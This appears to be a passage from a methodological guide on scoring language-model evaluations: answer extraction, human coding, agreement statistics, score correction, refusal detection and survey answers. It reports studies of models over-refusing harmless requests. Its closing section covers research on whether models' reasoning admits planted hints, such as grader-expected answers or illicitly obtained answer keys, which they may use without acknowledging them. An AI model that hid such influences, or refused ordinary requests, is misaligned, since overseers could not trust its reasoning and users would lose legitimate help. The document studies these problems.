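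A judge model can seem to grade badly when its output is parsed wrongly. Jo and colleagues had several models grade answers to trivia questions with the same published prompt. Qwen3-14B's answers scored 3.8% with Qwen3-32B as the judge, 56.4% with Qwen3-14B and 92.3% with R1-Llama-8B. In a sample of 100 verdicts, Qwen3-32B rejected 43 of the 51 answers that people accepted. It is the largest of these models and can presumably recognise a correct trivia answer, so the prompt or the handling of its output may have been at fault.

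A second run may return different verdicts even when every verdict is readable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts and took the last bracketed label in each output as the verdict. Only 4 of 17,000 outputs had no readable label, but repeating the default set-up with the same instructions, at the setting meant to remove randomness, changed which model won or whether they tied on 21.2% of prompts. The overall score moved by only about one point because the changes mostly cancelled out.

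Yorke chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many comparisons were close calls. Reading a stated answer should be far more repeatable than judging such close calls. Asking GPT-4.1 for only the label cut the changes between runs to 5.6% but raised the share of ties from 18.5% to 43.5%. That comparison changed other instructions as well, and Yorke had no human labels to show which verdicts were better. An evaluator who relies on individual labels should run the reading model twice on a sample, keep its raw output, and record anything other than a permitted label as missing.

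## Human coding, and correcting scores with a hand-coded sample

When a script and a reading model label the same response differently, someone has to read the response to find out which label is right. But people read slowly, and an evaluation can produce tens of thousands of responses. Readers also get tired, interpret some answers too generously and misunderstand instructions. The practical solution is to have people label a sample under strict rules, then use their labels to estimate how far off the automated score is.

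### What goes into a codebook

A codebook defines each permitted label and gives examples, including borderline ones. It needs a label for responses that don't commit to an answer, because coders will otherwise guess. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, a 2024 study in which models played personas, used false-belief tasks from child psychology. In one task, someone moves an object from a cupboard to a drawer while Maxi is away, and the model must say where Maxi will look. "Cupboard" counted as a pass, "drawer" as a failure, "In the kitchen" as "something else", and "I don't know!" as "nothing". The accuracy figures covered only passes and failures, but the other two labels make it possible to count the excluded replies.

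Such replies can be common. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, gave seven models 12 reasoning tasks from psychology, ten times each. Llama 2 70B gave no answer 41.7% of the time, while the other six models did so at most 2.5% of the time. If the only labels had been "correct" and "incorrect", Llama 2 70B's missing answers would have looked like bad reasoning.

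The codebook must also specify which part of a response to score when the parts conflict. In one response from Google's Bard, the reasoning showed that two cards had to be turned over, but the final answer named only one of them. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi judged correctness by the final answer alone and recorded the quality of the reasoning separately, so readers can use their figures to compare three rules.

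| Model | Answer and reasoning both right (%) | Answer right (%) | Answer or reasoning right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.2 | 80.9 | 81.7 |
| Claude 2 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 75.8 |
| Bard | 35.8 | 59.1 | 72.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 29.2 | 33.4 | 36.7 |

Claude 2's lead over Bard is 19 points under the strictest rule and 3 under the most generous one, so someone who chose the rule after seeing the responses could make the gap look large or small. These models are long out of date, but the choice of rule still has this effect.

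### Blind and independent coding

Coders should see the question, the options and the response, but not the model's name, the experimental condition or the script's label. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict of the judge model being tested. Unsure coders tend to go along with a displayed verdict, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

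On multiple-choice tests, coders should not see the answer key. They only need to record which option the response gives, and a program can then compare that letter with the key. Coders who can see the key are more likely to label a response that wavers between B and C as B when B is correct. For free-text answers, coders usually need the reference answer, so they cannot avoid this risk entirely.

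Blinding is rarely complete. In *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of chatbots' replies about coercive control, native speakers of nine languages coded about 15% of the replies without knowing which system had written a reply or how the other coders had labelled it. But coders can recognise a model by its style, and the wording of a prompt often reveals the condition.

Two or more people should label at least some of the same responses without conferring. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), five experimenters each coded all sessions of one test and 20% of the sessions of another. They agreed on over 95% of the shared items overall and over 88% in the worst case. The whole group then discussed the disagreements and any response a coder had flagged as unclear. In the persona study, a second coder labelled 30% of the responses, with 95% agreement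 and a kappa of 0.88.

The last step is adjudication, in which a third person or the whole group settles the disagreements. In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (Henkel, Boxer and colleagues, 2024), teachers marked 1,710 short answers by school pupils. Two markers disagreed on about 13% of the answers, and a third settled those cases. The reported kappa of 0.75 was calculated before adjudication. Calculating it afterwards would be pointless, because each answer then has a single label and there is no disagreement to measure.

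The 0.75 also depends on which answers were marked. Henkel and colleagues had removed blank answers and those that matched the model answer exactly, so the markers saw only answers that needed some judgement. Agreement would have been higher with the easy answers included. Kappa also falls when a label is rare, as in the earlier refusal example. In *Same question, different history* (2026), two language models acting as coders agreed on 97% of responses but had a kappa of only 0.60. Evaluators should therefore publish kappa with the raw agreement and the full table of both coders' labels.

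Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, manually sorted the responses of ten OpenAI models into correct, intuitive but wrong, and atypical. The article doesn't report how many coders there were or how well they agreed. Many responses were short phrases such as "30 days", which are hard to misread. For others, the researchers had to decide whether the response took account of a false assumption in the question, and readers cannot tell how consistent those decisions were.

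### Charity, fatigue and changing rules

When only one person codes the answers, there are no other labels to compare against, so mistakes are easy to miss. The risk is greater if the coder is an author who knows which result the paper predicts. If B is correct, such a coder may read "probably B, although C has its merits" as B for the model predicted to do well and as no answer for the model predicted to do poorly. Either reading is defensible, but using a different one for each model creates a difference in their scores.

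Fatigue can have a similar effect. If someone codes one model's responses in the morning and another's late in the day, lapses of attention will look like a difference between the models. Shuffling the responses spreads the lapses evenly across the models. Having the coder label some early responses again near the end shows whether their standards have changed.

Coders often find gaps in the rules only after they start coding. When a rule changes, they should recode everything they labelled under the old version and keep both sets of labels. The responses that prompted the change should not count towards the agreement figure, because the coders have already discussed them. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) excluded the items used to develop its rules before comparing a judge model with a human coder.

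For *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), two of the authors rated how certain each answer sounded. Kappa was 0.498 at first. The coders reread the definitions and rated the answers again, as their plan allowed, and kappa rose to 1.0. Perfect agreement on 359 such judgements is unusual for two people working separately. They may have adopted a simple word rule, such as counting every "might" as a hedge, or they may have discussed individual cases. The coders kept no record of adjudication, so readers cannot tell which from the published information.

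### High agreement on a wrong rule

The same study contains a more serious error, which its own authors found. They asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out the person or thing in question, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" Under the codebook, a reply that only asked for the missing information was an abstention, but both coders marked most of these replies as incorrect.

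Kappa was 0.853 on the 120 responses that both coders had coded for correctness, so their agreement did not reveal the problem. Both had wrongly marked all 19 requests for clarification among these responses as incorrect, and each shared mistake counted as an agreement.

Before the analysis, Sadi and colleagues compared the labels with the codebook's categories and noticed a mismatch. They reviewed 468 replies that contained clarifying or refusing language and relabelled 247 as abstentions, 238 of them replies to incomplete questions. This correction accounts for nearly all of the final 33.7% abstention rate on those questions. Without it, their error rate would have been as high as 68% instead of 52%. Sadi and colleagues had predicted more errors when information was missing, so the correction is more credible because it weakened their own result. They also published the original labels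 so that others can check each change.

Counting the labels can reveal this kind of mistake. If a study is designed to provoke requests for clarification and the coders record almost none, either the models behaved unexpectedly or the coders misread the rule.

Language models used as coders can also agree on a wrong label. In *How Do I ...?* (Neagu, Messer and colleagues, 2026), 11 models classified students' questions to a chatbot. One scheme used the label "interface" for questions about the learning platform. All 11 models gave it to a student's request for "the backend API for this wrapper", which was about programming. On a set of questions that three people also coded, the models agreed with one another more than the people did (0.532 against 0.472 on a version of kappa for several coders). This higher agreement doesn't show that the models were right more often.

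### Which responses to check

An evaluator who has sound human labels can use them to audit the automated ones. The choice of responses to audit determines which errors can be found, as two audits show. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared models reached through a programming interface with the same companies' chatbot websites. *LogicSkills* (Rabern, Mondorf and Plank, 2026) tested models on formal logic.

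| | Wang and colleagues | Rabern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the audit | 1,280, nearly all scored wrong or without a label | 100, scored right and wrong |
| First check | The first author | GPT-4o |
| Responses read by a person | 1,280 | 15 |
| Extraction errors | 17 | 1 clear, 1 ambiguous |
| Reported accuracy of extraction | 98.7% | 98–99% |

The two accuracy figures measure different things. Wang and colleagues took the lowest-scoring run for each condition and reviewed every response that the pipeline had marked incorrect or could not label. For one free-text benchmark, they instead reviewed 100 responses drawn at random. Excluding that benchmark, they found 14 pipeline errors in 1,180 responses, or 1.2%. If a model scores 90%, errors at this rate among the remaining 10% of responses would have lowered its score by at most about 0.1 percentage points. This is good evidence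 that the pipeline missed few correct answers.

The audit had little chance of finding wrong answers that the pipeline had marked right, because almost nobody read the responses marked right. On most of the benchmarks, these were around nine in ten of all responses. If 2% of them were wrong, a score of 90% would be 1.8 points too high. Such errors are plausible because the pipeline's main extractor was a language model that saw the question and, like xFinder, might have answered it itself. The study's main result is an average gap of 3.4 points between the two ways of reaching a model. Errors that were equally common with both ways would largely cancel out of that gap.

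Rabern and colleagues sampled both right and wrong responses, so their audit could detect both kinds of error. GPT-4o compared each response with the extracted answer and flagged five cases. A person then read those five and ten of the other 95. In the one clear error, the extractor had missed a change to part of the answer halfway through the response. But GPT-4o had also extracted the answers, and it may have misread the same responses again when checking them. Ten unflagged responses are too few to rule this out.

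A better audit draws a random sample from each group of automated labels: right, wrong and missing. The evaluator can read more from the groups where errors are likely, as long as the calculation gives each group its true weight. If blanks count as wrong, the estimated accuracy is

p = A · r₁ + (1 − A) · r₀

Here A is the automated score, r₁ is the share of responses scored right that coders also find right, and r₀ is the share of responses scored wrong that coders find right. If a script scores a model at 72.2%, r₁ is 99.7% and r₀ is 28.8%, the estimate is 0.722 × 0.997 + 0.278 × 0.288, or 80.0%. The audit by Wang and colleagues reports r₀ for most of their benchmarks but does not report r₁. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a more general estimator that starts from the same weighted average.

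### How many responses to check

A sample with no errors puts an upper limit on the error rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If extraction goes wrong on a share e of responses, the chance of finding no error in n random checks is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. A hundred checks without an error are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 error-free checks. One error in 100 checks raises the limit to nearly 5%.

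The rule applies separately to each group the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about. If a hundred checks spread evenly over ten models find no errors, each model has had only ten checks, and its error rate could still be as high as about 26%. The same limit applies to the ten unflagged responses in the *LogicSkills* audit. A script can extract one model's answers almost perfectly and fail on most of another's, so an overall error rate is little help in comparing models.

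### From error rates to a corrected score

Two error rates are enough to predict how far a score will be off. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of truly right responses that the method scores as right. Specificity (Sp) is the share of truly wrong responses that it scores as wrong. If p is the true accuracy, then

observed accuracy = p · Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the credit for right answers the method recognised, and the second is the credit for wrong answers it mistook for right ones. In the earlier formula for measured minus true accuracy, g is the second term, and p(1 − Se) is the share of answers that were right but lost to wrong or missing labels.

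Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, and the script's specificity is 0.99 for both. Its sensitivity is 0.99 for the first model, because that model nearly always uses the expected format, but 0.90 for the second, which uses it less often.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers scored right | 0.80 × 0.99 = 79.2% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 72.0% |
| Wrong answers scored right | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% | 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.2% |
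| Observed accuracy | 79.4% | 72.2% |

A leaderboard would show a gap of 7.2 points between two equally good models. If the evaluator knows the error rates, solving the equation for p removes the gap:

p = (observed accuracy + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The formula gives (0.722 − 0.01) / 0.89 = 0.80 for the second model and (0.794 − 0.01) / 0.98 = 0.80 for the first. It is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how to estimate the two rates, sensitivity and specificity, from a hand-coded sample. Sensitivity is the share of the responses coders find right that the machine also scored right. Specificity is the share of the responses coders find wrong that the machine also scored wrong.

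*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the estimator to estimate how often two comments on a scientific paper made a similar point. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of comments, and the researchers had reference labels for 164 pairs. Among these, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The corrected share is therefore (observed share − 0.032) / 0.840. For example, an observed share of 10% becomes 8.1%.

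The error rates are estimates, so a confidence interval has to include their uncertainty. The study repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing a new random set of papers and new values of sensitivity and specificity from the ranges that the small sample allowed. The spread of the results gives the interval.

### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how much better than chance the method separates right from wrong answers. If Se and Sp are both 0.6, the denominator is 0.2, and an error of one point in the observed score becomes an error of five points in the corrected score. If the method performs at chance, the denominator is zero and the corrected score is undefined.

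Even a good extraction method's error rates can be poorly measured if the hand-coded sample is small. In the example with an observed score of 72.2%, suppose that coders found 100 truly right responses and the script had scored 90 of them as right. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.84 to 0.96, which gives a corrected accuracy anywhere from 86% to 75%. With 1,000 truly right responses and the same 90% rate, the corrected accuracy ranges only from about 82% to 78%.

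Because most of the answers here are right, a one-point error in sensitivity moves the corrected score by about 0.9 points, while a one-point error in specificity moves it by about 0.2. For an accurate model, coders should therefore focus on finding out how many right answers the script misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to divide the hand-coded sample between right and wrong cases to shorten the confidence interval.

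With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether the items models recommended existed in a catalogue. For its film catalogue, the hand-coded sample contained only three items from outside the catalogue, so the specificity estimate was based on three labels. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The study kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

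No correction is possible if the automated method finds no cases. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model reported no defects in a batch of conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23. With an observed rate of zero, the formula's numerator is Sp − 1, which cannot be positive, so the formula would put the true rate at zero or less whatever the sensitivity.

The formula also assumes that the error rates in the hand-coded sample apply to all the responses being scored. These rates can differ even between two conditions of one experiment. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* tested whether a judge model could detect if a text mentioned a misleading cue in the prompt. The judge agreed with a human coder on 97% of texts overall, with a kappa of 0.94. But all three disagreements were in the condition with false evidence, where the judge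 misclassified 3 of the 14 texts that did not mention the cue. In the condition with a false answer, it misclassified none of 24. These numbers are small, but if the difference is real, a single correction for both conditions would be too small for the false-evidence condition and too large for the false-answer condition.

### Bounds for responses without a label

When a script finds no label in some responses, we can still bound accuracy without assuming how many of them are right. Suppose a script scores 70% of responses as right and finds no label in 10%. If its other labels are correct, accuracy is at least 70% (every unlabeled response is wrong) and at most 80% (every one is right). Excluding the unlabeled responses gives 70/90, or 77.8%, but this assumes that they are right as often as the rest.

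The width of the range equals the share of unparsed responses. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the pipeline failed to label 71 of 102,048 responses, so the missing labels can change overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. If one model's range is 70% to 80% and another's is 75% to 77%, the labels do not show which model is better. Reading a random sample of the first model's unparsed responses would quickly narrow its range.

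A training experiment in *LogicSkills* shows how wide the range can become. Rabern and colleagues trained a small Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to construct counterexamples. They then tested it on a different task, choosing the conclusions that follow from a set of premises.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with a readable choice (%) | 97.3 | 61.0 |
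| Accuracy, blanks counted as wrong (%) | 36.7 | 21.3 |
| Accuracy among readable choices (%) | 37.7 | 35.0 |
| Range with blanks anywhere from all wrong to all right (%) | 36.7–39.4 | 21.3–60.3 |

We cannot tell from the labels alone whether the 15-point drop means the model got worse at judging arguments, because the second range contains the whole of the first. The researchers looked at the unreadable responses and found that many repeated the list of conclusions or went round in circles without choosing any. Such responses contain no hidden right answer, so 21.3% is an accurate measure of how many questions the model answered correctly. The upper bound matters only for the hypothetical question of how well the model would have done if it had always made a choice.

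### Adding the average human correction

Bounds do not account for false extractions, and the Rogan–Gladen estimator requires two separate error rates. Prediction-powered inference is simpler. The evaluator scores all N responses automatically, has people code a random n of them, and adds the average difference between the human and the machine scores:

p = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ + (1/n) · Σ (hⱼ − mⱼ)

Here m is 1 if the machine scores a response as right and 0 otherwise, and h is the same for the human coders. The first sum covers all the responses and the second only the hand-coded ones. A right answer that the machine scored as wrong adds 1 to the second sum, a wrong answer that it scored as right subtracts 1, and all other responses add nothing.

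Suppose a script scores 5,000 responses at 72.2%, and coders read 400 of them. They find 32 right answers that the script scored wrong and one wrong answer that it scored right. The correction is 31/400, or 7.75 points, and the corrected accuracy is 79.95%. The approximate 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 · √( Var(h − m)/n + Var(m)/N )

where Var is the variance. In the example, this gives plus or minus 3.0 points. If the evaluator ignored the script and relied on the 400 human labels alone, the interval would be plus or minus 3.9 points, and it would take about 700 human labels to match the combined estimate. The advantage grows as extraction improves. With a sensitivity of 0.99 instead of 0.90, the same 400 labels would give an interval of about 1.5 points either way.

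*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (Kartáč, Lango and Dušek, 2026) applied this method to answer extraction. Eight models solved travel problems, such as finding the last train before sunset, both as isolated tasks and in conversation with a user. The researchers wanted natural replies, so they did not prescribe an answer format, and they used Qwen3-30B to extract the answers. They checked 5,760 extracted answers by hand, 30 for each combination of task, model and setting. Extraction was right on 95% to 99% of answers, depending on the task. On 160 answers that two people checked, kappa was 0.94.

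Accuracy also varied by model, from 93.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98.6% for Command A, so uncorrected scores could have favoured some models. After a separate correction for each combination, most models still did significantly worse in conversation than on the isolated tasks. However, 30 checks per combination is a small sample. If coders find no errors in 30 answers, the method neither corrects the score nor widens the interval, although the true error rate could be almost 10%. The averages over all eight tasks are more reliable because they use 240 checks per model and setting.

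Prediction-powered inference requires the hand-coded sample to be random, but it doesn't require the machine's error rates to be the same for every kind of response. A sample of responses scored as wrong, such as the one in the audit by Wang and colleagues, would mostly reveal right answers that the machine missed, which would make the estimate too high. The interval also assumes that the two samples are independent, which is roughly true if coders read a small part of a large set. Above all, the method assumes that the human labels are correct. If an evaluator had used the original labels of Sadi and colleagues to correct an automated score, the corrected score would have included the coders' mistake about requests for clarification, and the interval would not have reflected that mistake.

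If the machine labels are poor, the difference between human and machine scores varies so much that the combined estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the machine labels a weight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes it as

p = h̄ + λ · (m̄_all − m̄_sample)

where h̄ is the average human score in the sample, and the other two terms are the average machine scores over all responses and in the sample. With λ = 1, this is the estimator above. With λ = 0, it ignores the machine. The evaluator chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

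Prediction-powered inference needs a new hand-coded sample from every model. But an evaluator using the Rogan–Gladen formula can in principle reuse error rates measured on earlier models, as long as the extraction method labels the new model's responses just as accurately. Scripts often fail to meet this condition. In the earlier comparison of 36 models, error rates measured on Phi-4 would have left uncorrected nearly all the points Llama-3 70B lost to extraction errors on MATH.

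## Labels without an answer key: refusals, opinions and admitted influences

Correcting a score with human labels only works if people agree on what each label means. On a mathematics test they do, and researchers can check the model's answers against an answer key. Other studies, such as counts of refusals or surveys of a model's opinions, have no answer key, and the labels themselves are the results.

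Errors are harder to notice in these studies. Hugging Face found the errors in DROP after noticing implausibly low scores, but nobody knows beforehand how many harmless requests a new model will refuse, so 5% and 35% both look plausible. Readers who understand a response can also label it differently because they disagree about what counts as a refusal.

### Refusals by keyword

A keyword script labels a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list. *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) used phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry", "As an AI language model" and "It is not recommended to". This works on models that refuse in stock phrases. For example, when someone asked Llama 2 how to kill the lights in a room, it apologised and declined to explain how to harm any living thing.

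The script can err in both directions, as these invented responses show.

| Response | Keyword label | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry to hear about the leak. First, turn off the water." | Refusal | Help |
| "It is not recommended to mix these cleaners, as they give off toxic gas." | Refusal | Help |
| "Let's talk about something else." | No refusal | Refusal |
| "People could get hurt, so I'll leave it there." | No refusal | Refusal |

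A longer list of refusal phrases catches more refusals but also matches helpful responses more often. Searching only the opening words of a response avoids some false matches but misses a refusal that follows a friendly first paragraph.

Keyword matching worked well enough in *SCANS*, which tested a way to stop models from refusing harmless requests. Cao and colleagues hired three people from outside the project to judge responses from Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, and the refusal rates they found were close to those from the keyword script. Only overall rates were compared, so missed refusals and false matches may have cancelled out. But the method cut Llama-2-7B's refusals of harmless requests on one test from 58.0% to 9.2%, and a few mislabelled responses could not have produced a drop of that size. Both models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about newer models, which may phrase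 their refusals differently.

### Three readers, a classifier and a keyword list

That test was XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used it in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* to compare keyword matching with WildGuard, a trained classifier that detects refusals. Three of the researchers independently labelled the responses to all 450 requests.

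| Comparison | Responses | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard with the human consensus | 401 | 96.3 | 0.93 |
| Keywords with the human consensus | 401 | 90.0 | 0.80 |
| Annotators with one another | 450 | 89.7–95.3 | 0.79–0.91 |

The first two rows leave out the 49 responses on which the annotators disagreed, so they don't show that WildGuard agrees with people better than people agree with one another. On all 450 responses, WildGuard matched the majority label 89.5% of the time. The two percentages imply that it matched the majority on only about 17 of those 49.

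The first and third annotators agreed with each other on 95.3% of responses, but each agreed with the second on only 89.7%. WildGuard agreed with the second annotator on 94.9% and with the other two on 88.0% and 90.0%. The second annotator and WildGuard seem to have counted a broader range of responses as refusals than the other two did. The benefit of using WildGuard instead of keywords therefore depends on whose labels are the standard. WildGuard's agreement with the second annotator was 10.8 points higher than the keywords', but its agreement with the first was only 0.4 points higher.

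Joad and colleagues give examples of contested responses that WildGuard labelled as refusals. When asked where to take a friend for dinner, a model asked what food the friend liked. When asked how to annihilate bed bugs, it said that as an AI it could not give specific pest control advice, then offered general information. In a third response, a model called a question about the weakness of black olives strange and offensive, and corrected its premise.

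Whether these are refusals depends on the purpose of the study. Joad and colleagues were interested in many kinds of non-compliance, including replies to requests that are too vague to answer, so they reasonably counted a request for more information. Someone who wants to know whether a model turns away harmless users would probably count the dinner response as help. If all 49 contested responses could be counted either way, that choice could change a study's refusal rate by up to 11 percentage points, even if everyone read the responses correctly.

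The experiments also show how a keyword list can suggest an effect that isn't there. Joad and colleagues changed a model's internal activations to alter how it refused. In one test on 50 harmful requests, the number of refusals that cited the model's nature or limited abilities rose from 6 to 26, though the model still refused almost every request. A keyword list without such phrases would have shown a fall in refusals.

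### A safety classifier that misses refusals

A classifier can also be accurate at its own task but useless for counting refusals. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained several versions of Gemma-2-9B to refuse harmful requests, then gave them the harmless prompts from XSTest. They compared a keyword list with Llama Guard 3, a classifier that detects harmful content.

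| Version of Gemma-2-9B | Refusals by keyword (%) | Refusals by Llama Guard 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Trained on example responses | 36.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on examples with reasoning | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Trained on preferred and rejected responses | 31.6 | 0.8 |

A polite refusal contains nothing harmful, so Llama Guard labels it safe. An evaluator who relied on its figures would have concluded that all four versions refused few harmless requests.

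*Beyond Shallow Alignment* attributes the reversed order for the base model to refusals that contain no stock phrases. That may be right, but Llama Guard's 3.2% is poor evidence for it, because a classifier that labels refusals as safe would not flag them. The figure amounts to eight responses, few enough to read. The study justifies its keywords mainly by citing the check in *SCANS*, which used a different list on different models. A few dozen hand-labelled responses from the study's own models would have been better evidence.

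### Eight ways to answer a survey

Researchers who give models opinion surveys need one label from a fixed list, and they have used very different methods to get it. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on ten open models. Each model received a description of a real survey participant, including ideology and party, and had to predict that person's answer. The surveys covered votes in the 2016 US election and the 2017 and 2025 German elections, and American attitudes to social change. With different answer scales and sampling settings, the study produced 32 million simulated responses.

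Three of the methods read token probabilities: plain first-token scoring, a version that blocks all tokens except the options, and one that supplies the first words of the reply. Another three use constrained decoding to make the model pick an option, reason before picking one, or give a probability for every option. In the last two, the model answers freely and then classifies its own response, either by choosing one option or by assigning probabilities to the options.

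The table shows how much five of the other methods improved on plain first-token scoring in predicting individual answers. Improvement is measured in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. The last column, a version of kappa for several labellers, shows how consistently the largest models gave the same answer when the options appeared as letters or as full text, and in the original or reversed order.

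| Method | US vote 2016 | German vote 2017 | German vote 2025 | US attitudes 2021 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token scoring | – | – | – | – | 0.27 |
| First words supplied | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.06 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | +0.15 | +0.24 | +0.22 | +0.02 | 0.74 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | +0.14 | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.05 | 0.69 |
| Probability for every option | +0.12 | +0.23 | +0.22 | +0.01 | 0.60 |
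| Free answer, then classification | +0.13 | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.04 | 0.76 |

Restricted choice did best on all three votes. Part of its lead comes from extraction failures. Ahnert and colleagues counted invalid responses as wrong, and the probability methods produced more of them, especially with reasoning models. The choice of method made little difference on the attitude questions.

The ranking was different for groups of people, such as all women or all residents of one state. Asking for a probability for every option gave the best results overall, although it was not significantly better than first-token scoring on the American vote. This is probably because people who fit the same short description can vote differently. For example, one participant, an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas, reported voting for Clinton. A method that returns a single option will probably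 assign everyone with that profile to Trump, while probabilities can account for exceptions.

Reasoning did not help consistently. Adding a reasoning field before the restricted choice lowered F1 by 0.01 to 0.02 on the three votes and raised it by 0.04 on the attitude questions. Switching on the hidden reasoning of two Qwen3 models did not consistently improve how well they matched groups, and sometimes made the match worse. This agrees with Sprague and colleagues' finding that written reasoning mainly helps with mathematics and logic. Ahnert and colleagues tested only the models' default style of reasoning, so a more structured approach might do better.

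### Does a forced choice create the opinion?

In that study, people's actual answers served as the answer key. A model's own opinions have no such key, so the method that best predicts voters isn't necessarily the best one for recording those opinions.

A forced choice is better evidence of an opinion if the model chooses the same option when the format changes. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software for giving questionnaires to models, summarises earlier tests of nine models. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same after one change to the options.

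| Change | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Llama-3.3-70B (%) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed order | 8 | 50 | 69 |
| "Don't know" removed | 39 | 73 | 76 |
| Even number of options | 27 | 60 | 55 |

Llama-3.1-8B chose the same option more than 20 times as often when that option was listed last as when it was listed first, so its answers are mostly a product of the format. The two larger models were steadier but still changed about a quarter of their answers when "don't know" was removed from the list. Six of the nine models chose the middle significantly more often when a five-point scale offered a midpoint, and eight did so on an eleven-point scale.

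A model's answers can also depend on which other questions are in the prompt. Kreutner and colleagues had models predict how warmly survey participants felt towards various groups, on a scale from 0 to 100. When Llama-3.3-70B received all 16 questions in one prompt instead of separately, its answers matched the distribution of human answers about 8% more closely, but the average error for individual people barely changed.

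In a 2024 study by Röttger and others, cited by Ahnert and colleagues, telling models to take a clear stance changed the options they picked. Better extraction would not remove this effect, because the label already matches what the model wrote.

A forced answer still validly measures what the model does when it has to choose, which is useful to a company whose product requires the model to pick one of four buttons. Before calling that answer an opinion, an evaluator should also ask the question with a "no opinion" option and, separately, as an open question. Suppose a model takes no position in 70 of 100 open-ended answers but picks "agree" in 90 of 100 forced ones. Reporting only that the model agrees 90% of the time would hide that it usually takes no position when it can answer freely. The report should include both figures and the wording that produced them.

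### Does the reasoning admit the hint?

Some safety researchers want to monitor models by reading their written reasoning, which is useful only if the reasoning reveals what influenced the answer. To test this, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then call the reasoning faithful if it acknowledges the hint.

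The result depends heavily on who or what does the checking. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which 12 open reasoning models had switched to the hinted answer.

| Classifier | Procedure | Labelled faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns | Searches for 38 regular expressions, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4 |
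| Pipeline | Applies the patterns, then has three language models vote on cases without a match | 82.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judges every case | 69.7 |

The patterns detect mentions of the hint, while Sonnet's task was to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. For example, a model's reasoning might mention that a professor suggested B, then work through the chemistry and also arrive at B. The patterns label this case faithful because the professor is mentioned, but Sonnet labels it unfaithful because the reasoning presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

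The pipeline mixes the two definitions. According to the companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the pipeline's three language models were given Sonnet's prompt, which asked whether the answer depended on the hint. But they saw only the cases in which no pattern had matched. About nine in ten of the pipeline's "faithful" labels came from the patterns, so the pipeline never applied the stricter question to those cases. It accepted 2,046 cases that Sonnet rejected, and at least 1,200 of them must have come from the patterns.

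The disagreement also varied with the kind of hint.

| Planted hint | Cases | Pipeline (%) | Sonnet (%) | Agreement (%) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3 | 53.9 | 56.5 | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6 | 35.5 | 50.9 | 0.11 |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 0.36 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6 | 77.7 | 80.8 | 0.42 |
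| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 88.4 | 79.4 | 82.3 | 0.35 |

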